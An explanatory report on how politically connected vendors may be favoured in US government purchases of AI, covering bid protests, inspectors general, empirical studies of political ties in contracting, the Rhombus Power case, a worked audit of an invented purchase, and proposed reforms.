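A protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is usually the quickest way to challenge a purchase. A company normally has ten days to file after it learns of the problem. If the company files soon enough after the award, the agency must pause the contract unless the agency finds in writing that the work cannot wait. The company's outside lawyers can read competitors' offers and the evaluators' notes, but cannot show them to their client. The GAO decides within 100 days. Agencies nearly always follow its recommendations, and about half of protesters get some relief, mostly because the agency corrects a mistake before the GAO rules.

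The Court of Federal Claims can give orders, but filing a case there does not automatically pause the contract. Both the court and the Government Accountability Office presume that officials acted in good faith, so a company needs strong evidence to prove political bias. A scoring mistake is much easier to prove. A company may therefore win without a ruling on its claim of political bias. Similarly, Amazon got the court to halt work on JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, over how one part of Microsoft's bid was scored.

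Agencies now also use AI to judge bids, which can make the procurement file harder to check. One contractor sued over a $450 million Army award, alleging that the Army had used AI inappropriately to make the decision (Robles, 2026, *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*). If evaluators rely on a model, the file should include their prompts and the model's answers, and name the model's developer in case that company is bidding.

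### Why companies can rarely protest AI deals

The GAO reviews other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's July 2025 AI deals, mainly to decide whether the agency was allowed to use one. This kind of review does not cover a company's complaint that the Pentagon scored a rival's prototype unfairly. A protest can still succeed if the agency was not allowed to use the agreement. In 2018 Oracle challenged a cloud-computing production agreement with REAN Cloud, which the Pentagon had announced at up to $950 million and then cut to $65 million. The GAO sustained the protest because the earlier prototype agreement had not provided for production work and REAN had not finished the prototype.

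In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims refused to hear SpaceX's complaint about rocket-development agreements, but its judges have since heard disputes over prototypes meant to lead to a purchase. The frontier-model agreements would probably fit that description, since OpenAI said its own was designed to lead to production, but nobody has tested this in court.

Companies that sell through resellers often cannot challenge a purchase. As the Ask Sage protests showed, the GAO treats them as suppliers, not bidders, and the courts take a similar view. Percipient.ai, which makes software for analysing images, complained that an intelligence agency and its main contractor had ignored its product. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, held that only an actual or would-be bidder for the main contract could sue. The rule keeps disappointed subcontractors from stopping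 projects, but it often also excludes the companies most likely to notice favouritism towards a competing model.

### Inspectors general, Congress and public records

Inspectors general could review deals that nobody can protest, because they do not need a losing bidder to file a complaint. But the president can remove them. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, and the White House said it wanted people who would support the administration's priorities. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals had broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons, but did not reinstate anyone. The Senate has since confirmed some successors. The new inspector general at Veterans Affairs had advised the secretary whose department she now audits. She may do the job well, but fewer people would believe a report from her that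 cleared the secretary.

The Office of Government Ethics also lost its director in February 2025. Its disclosure forms are still useful because senior officials must report most share trades within 45 days. Outsiders learned of Emil Michael's sale of xAI shares this way. Special government employees often file confidential forms instead.

Members of Congress who do not control a committee can only request information, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's letters about xAI show how little that can achieve. Democrats swept the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Fortune, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas in any chamber they control. Companies may be reluctant to help. Defense One reported that the White House has told contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold anything the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. Presidents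 have a real interest in keeping advice confidential, and contractors sometimes hold records of it. But a vendor that depends on the administration for business now has a strong reason to withhold any document that might be privileged.

Journalists can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act. The president's closest staff are exempt from the Act, but an agency's copy of a White House email is not, so a reporter could ask GSA for messages about Grok. The agency might still withhold advice that officials gave before a decision, and it can withhold confidential business information. When an agency uses an "other transaction agreement", a separate law protects the proposals and business plans that companies submitted in confidence. That protection lasts five years, which is longer than most frontier models stay on sale.

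### What political ties do to contracts on average

Economists and political scientists have measured whether political ties change who gets contracts, which these reviews rarely establish. They cannot just compare connected companies with others, because a large, capable company is likely to have both more contracts and more political ties. The better studies use an event that changed a company's connections but not its abilities.

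*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compares US companies' federal contracts before and after the 1994 election, when Republicans took both houses of Congress. Companies whose directors had ties to the winning party saw a large rise in contracts, while those tied to the losing party saw a large fall. The result held when the study controlled for industry and other differences between companies.

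Lithuania banned corporate donations to parties from January 2012. Baltrunaite (2020), in *Political Contributions and Public Procurement*, compared past donors with other companies and found that the donors' chance of winning a tender fell by five percentage points after the ban. The working version, Baltrunaite (2017), covers 250,000 contracts and more than 8,000 companies. Donors' chances fell only in tenders with several bidders, and before the ban they had won by a narrow margin unusually often. This suggests that officials had been telling them what competitors bid, as the Pentagon's consultants did in the Ill Wind scandal.

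The same working paper estimates that donors cut their prices by 24 per cent after the ban. Public purchasing was about 14 per cent of Lithuania's GDP, and donors won 29 per cent of contracts, so the extra cost before the ban was roughly 1 per cent of GDP (0.14 × 0.29 × 0.24). This assumes that the ban caused the whole price cut.

In South Korea, a new president put people from his old university and his former company in charge of state-owned firms. The number of such chief executives in a sample of 42 firms rose from 3 to 12. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2017) found that private companies run by people from the same networks then gained yearly contracts worth about 3 per cent of their assets. Most of the gain came from the state firms whose new heads they knew, so a general change of policy is an unlikely cause.

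Construction contracts between the newly linked firms were also about 40 percentage points more likely to run into trouble, such as delays or building mistakes, and 20 points more likely to rise in cost. Schoenherr then looked at contracts signed just before a connected boss arrived. These were no more likely than others to run into trouble, but their costs still rose more often. Connected bosses therefore seem to have done damage by choosing weaker companies and later agreeing to higher prices, rather than by supervising badly.

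American evidence suggests that political connections also help companies after a contract is awarded. Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021), in *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, studied sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. They found that connected companies bid low and later renegotiated better amounts, deadlines and incentives. An early draft, *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016), used a different method, comparing companies that had backed narrow election winners with those that had backed narrow losers. One more winning ally made a company 2 per cent more likely to get a contract, 1.9 per cent more likely to have its value raised and 2.7 per cent more likely to have its deadline extended. These effects are small for any one contract. The draft also found that politically connected companies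 later produced more patents, so their better access to contracts was not entirely wasteful.

*Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting* (Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs, 2022) scored federal contracts from 2004 to 2015 on seven warning signs of favouritism, such as a lack of competing bids. Raising a contractor's donations from $10,000 to $5 million increased the score by a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a typical contract from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Donations to the president's party mattered most, and donations had a larger effect in agencies with less independence from politicians.

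*Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts* found that companies in the Czech Republic that gave 10 per cent more to a party that gained power got 0.5 to 0.6 per cent more in contracts. The effect appeared only under less restrictive buying procedures.

Public contracts in Hungary show signs of both political favour and political punishment. *Grand corruption and government change* (Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, 2019) examined 21,000 central-government contract awards in Hungary and Britain around the changes of government in 2010. It looked for companies whose success in winning contracts changed sharply with the government and whose contracts also carried warning signs of corruption. These companies held 50 to 60 per cent of the market in Hungary and about 10 per cent in Britain. Some honest companies would fit the pattern by chance, so the British figure in particular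 may overstate favouritism.

The Hungarian construction company Közgép became the largest recipient of government contracts after Viktor Orbán, an old school friend of its owner, took office. The two men quarrelled publicly in 2014. The authorities then found many irregularities in the owner's contracts, cancelled some of the contracts and barred the company from bidding for three years. If the irregularities were real, officials had overlooked them while the two men were friends.

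### Applying the studies to four sellers

None of these studies can show that a particular AI contract was unfair, and they would be hard to repeat for frontier models. Suppose two of four sellers have close ties to a new president, and exactly two sellers gain business after the election. Four sellers form six possible pairs, so the two that gain would be the two connected companies one time in six by chance alone. Even a perfect match between ties and gains would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism.

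Researchers could use data on individual orders to check whether agencies run by close allies of the president choose a politically connected company's model more often than independent agencies do, as one would expect from Fazekas and colleagues' results. But when an agency buys through a reseller, the contract data may list the reseller as the seller instead of the model's developer. GSA could solve this by publishing the developer's name with every order.

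The findings on renegotiation probably apply best to AI purchases, because the $1 offers resemble low opening bids and most of the money in the Pentagon's agreements depends on later decisions. The Korean result applies where a friend of the company runs the purchasing office, though the failures of a badly chosen chatbot are harder to see than those of a badly built bridge. The Czech result is a reason to watch other transaction agreements and reseller deals closely.

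The 1994 result is harder to apply, because companies can build new ties faster than their directors change. OpenAI's president gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC only after Trump had won, so a study that classed companies by their ties before the election would miss the gift. The gift is also five times the top of the range in Fazekas and colleagues' main comparison, so their estimate may not hold for it.

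Leaked prices, as in Lithuania, matter less when several vendors get agreements with the same ceiling or charge almost nothing. Leaked test questions would be more valuable. Hungary provides the weakest evidence of how common favouritism is in America, because its government had also weakened the courts and auditors. The fall of the Hungarian company Közgép is still a useful warning about deals that depend on a friendship.

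### Rhombus Power

Reporters can sometimes find what a bid protest would miss. On 29 October 2026, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published an investigation of Rhombus Power, which sells AI that it says can predict military events. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the system forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead and "almost to the day".

POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* describes how retired generals and former officials introduced Roy to military leaders and praised his products. One adviser was Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama and managing partner of the consultancy WestExec. When money from Special Operations Command was in doubt, Roy wrote to her that "it would be best if you talked to the Commander". The email is evidence that Roy wanted her to intervene, but not that she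 talked to the commander or that the commander changed anything.

According to former employees, officials and military assessments, Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised. Military officials warned the company several times to stop going around the contracting staff. Rhombus nevertheless won a contract worth up to $200 million in September 2025. A former vice president sued in the summer of 2026, accusing the company of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do. A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated the former vice president's allegations and found no evidence to corroborate them.

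The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, lists a Rhombus platform that it moved into regular use in 2020 to help with budgets and other decisions (DIU's *Rhombus Power Inc*). This suggests Rhombus had more to sell than connections, but a budgeting tool is not evidence that the company can predict wars.

Roy has claimed that about 25,000 of some 32,000 predictions by one Rhombus product in 2023 were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*. That is 78 per cent, but readers can't judge the figure without knowing how hard the predictions were. A system that predicted every morning that North Korea would not launch a missile that day would be right far more often. The military could test the product by comparing its dated forecasts with those of military analysts on the same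 questions.

Rhombus does not make frontier models, so its case is only partly comparable. It shows that political closeness need not follow party lines, since a company with prominent Democratic advisers won its large contract under Trump. It also shows how a company can gain access to officials without registered lobbying. Kyle Rempfer, who reported the investigation, suggested in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that officials find a "strategic adviser" less alarming than a lobbyist. An agency can reduce the problem by logging every time someone approaches its leaders on a vendor's behalf, whatever that person calls themselves.

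### Warning signs and innocent explanations

The cases and studies so far suggest ten signs worth checking. Each has an innocent explanation that is often true.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The agency cancels or skips a competition | An existing contract already offers the product on good terms |
| Only one product meets a requirement | Staff need that feature for a particular task |
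| The pass mark or topic weights change after testing | Testers found a fault in the test |
| A senior official asks for one vendor by name | That vendor was the only one missing from the catalogue |
| An official with a tie has no recusal on file | The official had no part in the purchase |
| A vendor deals with leaders instead of contracting staff | The leaders invited every vendor to brief them |
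| The price or deadline grows soon after the award | More staff use the product than expected |
| The agency does not publish the terms | They reveal security details or trade secrets |
| One vendor gets a harsher penalty than others | Its breach was worse, or it had been warned before |
| Officials find faults only after a quarrel | The quarrel prompted the first thorough inspection |

A change to a contract after signing is, on its own, almost no evidence of favouritism, because such changes are common. Brogaard and colleagues found in a draft paper that agencies changed 72.8 per cent of large federal contracts after signing them. A change to the pass mark once officials know the scores is far more suspicious.

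Signs that a purchase was steered also add up only if they have separate causes. Suppose unexplained cancellations are four times as common in steered purchases as in honest ones. Someone who put the chance of steering at 10 per cent and then saw such a cancellation should raise it to about 31 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 64 per cent. But if the agency cancelled the competition and skipped the usual meetings because of the same deadline, the second sign adds very little.

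### Checking an invented purchase

Suppose an agency plans a competition among four vendors to supply an AI assistant, and sets the pass mark on its accuracy test at 92 per cent. One vendor, an invented company called Kestrel, scores 91, and the other three pass. The next day the agency lowers the mark to 90. A week later it cancels the competition and orders Kestrel's model through a reseller for 10,000 staff, at $25 per user per month, or $3 million a year. Within four months the order has grown to $5.25 million. Kestrel's founder has given $5 million to the president's super PAC, and the deputy secretary used to advise the company.

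| Doubt | Document that would settle it | What it should show if the purchase was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Did the deputy secretary take part? | Her recusal memo, calendar and emails | A recusal from before the competition, and no later contact |
| Why did the order grow? | The contract change and the usage records | More users at the same price |
| Why did the pass mark fall? | The dated test plan and its change log | A fault in the test, and the same correction for every vendor |
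| Why did the agency cancel? | The cancellation memo and all four price quotes | A better deal through the reseller |

An auditor finds documents that clear up two doubts about the purchase. The deputy secretary recused herself in January, and her emails never mention Kestrel. The usage records show 17,500 users, which at $25 per user per month comes to exactly $5.25 million a year.

According to the change log, three questions in the test had wrong answers. That justifies dropping those questions and rescoring every vendor, but not lowering the pass mark. The other three vendors had already passed, so the lower mark helped only Kestrel. Kestrel was the cheapest vendor according to the cancellation memo, but two competitors had quoted $22 and $24.

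The auditor can now say that the agency made an exception to its own rules for one company and gave a false reason for it. The agency may have done this because of the donation, or because an evaluator liked the product. To find out, the auditor would need to learn who asked for the new pass mark, and when. Either way, the agency should rescore the test and run the competition it cancelled.

Who could obtain the evidence depends on the document. Any citizen could probably find the larger order in public contract data. A competitor could protest the order if it had its own catalogue contract, but not if it sold only through resellers. In a protest, the competitor's lawyers might see the test plan. Obtaining the deputy secretary's emails would probably require an inspector general or a subpoena.

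### Proposed reforms

In its 2026 report on the business of military AI, the Brennan Center noted that industry leaders increasingly help make policy on buying, testing and overseeing products they profit from. It argued for oversight at every stage, from acquisition through training and refinement to deployment. The evidence on renegotiation supports this, since a review that ends when the contract is awarded would miss much of the advantage that politically connected companies get.

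The main objection to audits and challenges is that they delay purchases. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for contractors, argues that many AI projects fail because "procurement could not move at mission speed". Its members profit from faster buying, but slow purchases do leave agencies with old models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered faster but riskier ways of buying new technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Supporters of oversight and supporters of faster buying conflict less over records than over approvals, since saving the test plan before testing takes minutes, while another committee could add months.

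In December 2024, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt introduced a bipartisan bill that would have required competition when the Pentagon buys foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run. The bill would have made it harder to arrange a deal directly with one company. It would have done less about the July 2025 awards, because the Pentagon did invite offers for those and the main doubt is how it chose among them.

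Lithuania's experience with tighter donation rules may not carry over to the United States, because the existing US ban on contractors' contributions does not cover the largest gifts, which executives make with their own money. Lithuania also halved the limit on personal donations and gave parties public funding, but Congress could not easily copy the limit because US courts have struck down caps on gifts to super PACs.

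Fazekas and colleagues favour protecting contracting staff from political pressure in the agencies where donations have the largest effect. This would help no matter which party is in power, without anyone having to prove bribery. But it could also make officials less responsive to elected leaders' legitimate priorities, so the protection should cover how bids are scored and leave those leaders to choose what to buy.

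Congress could also close the reseller gap by letting a developer protest when an agency adds a competing developer's model to a reseller's contract without competition. To limit delay, it could allow these protests only on the ground that the agency refused to consider a comparable offer, and require a decision within 30 days. For other transaction agreements, Congress could require the Pentagon to publish the number of offers, the selection criteria and the main terms, with security details removed, so that losing companies could at least tell whether they had reason to complain.
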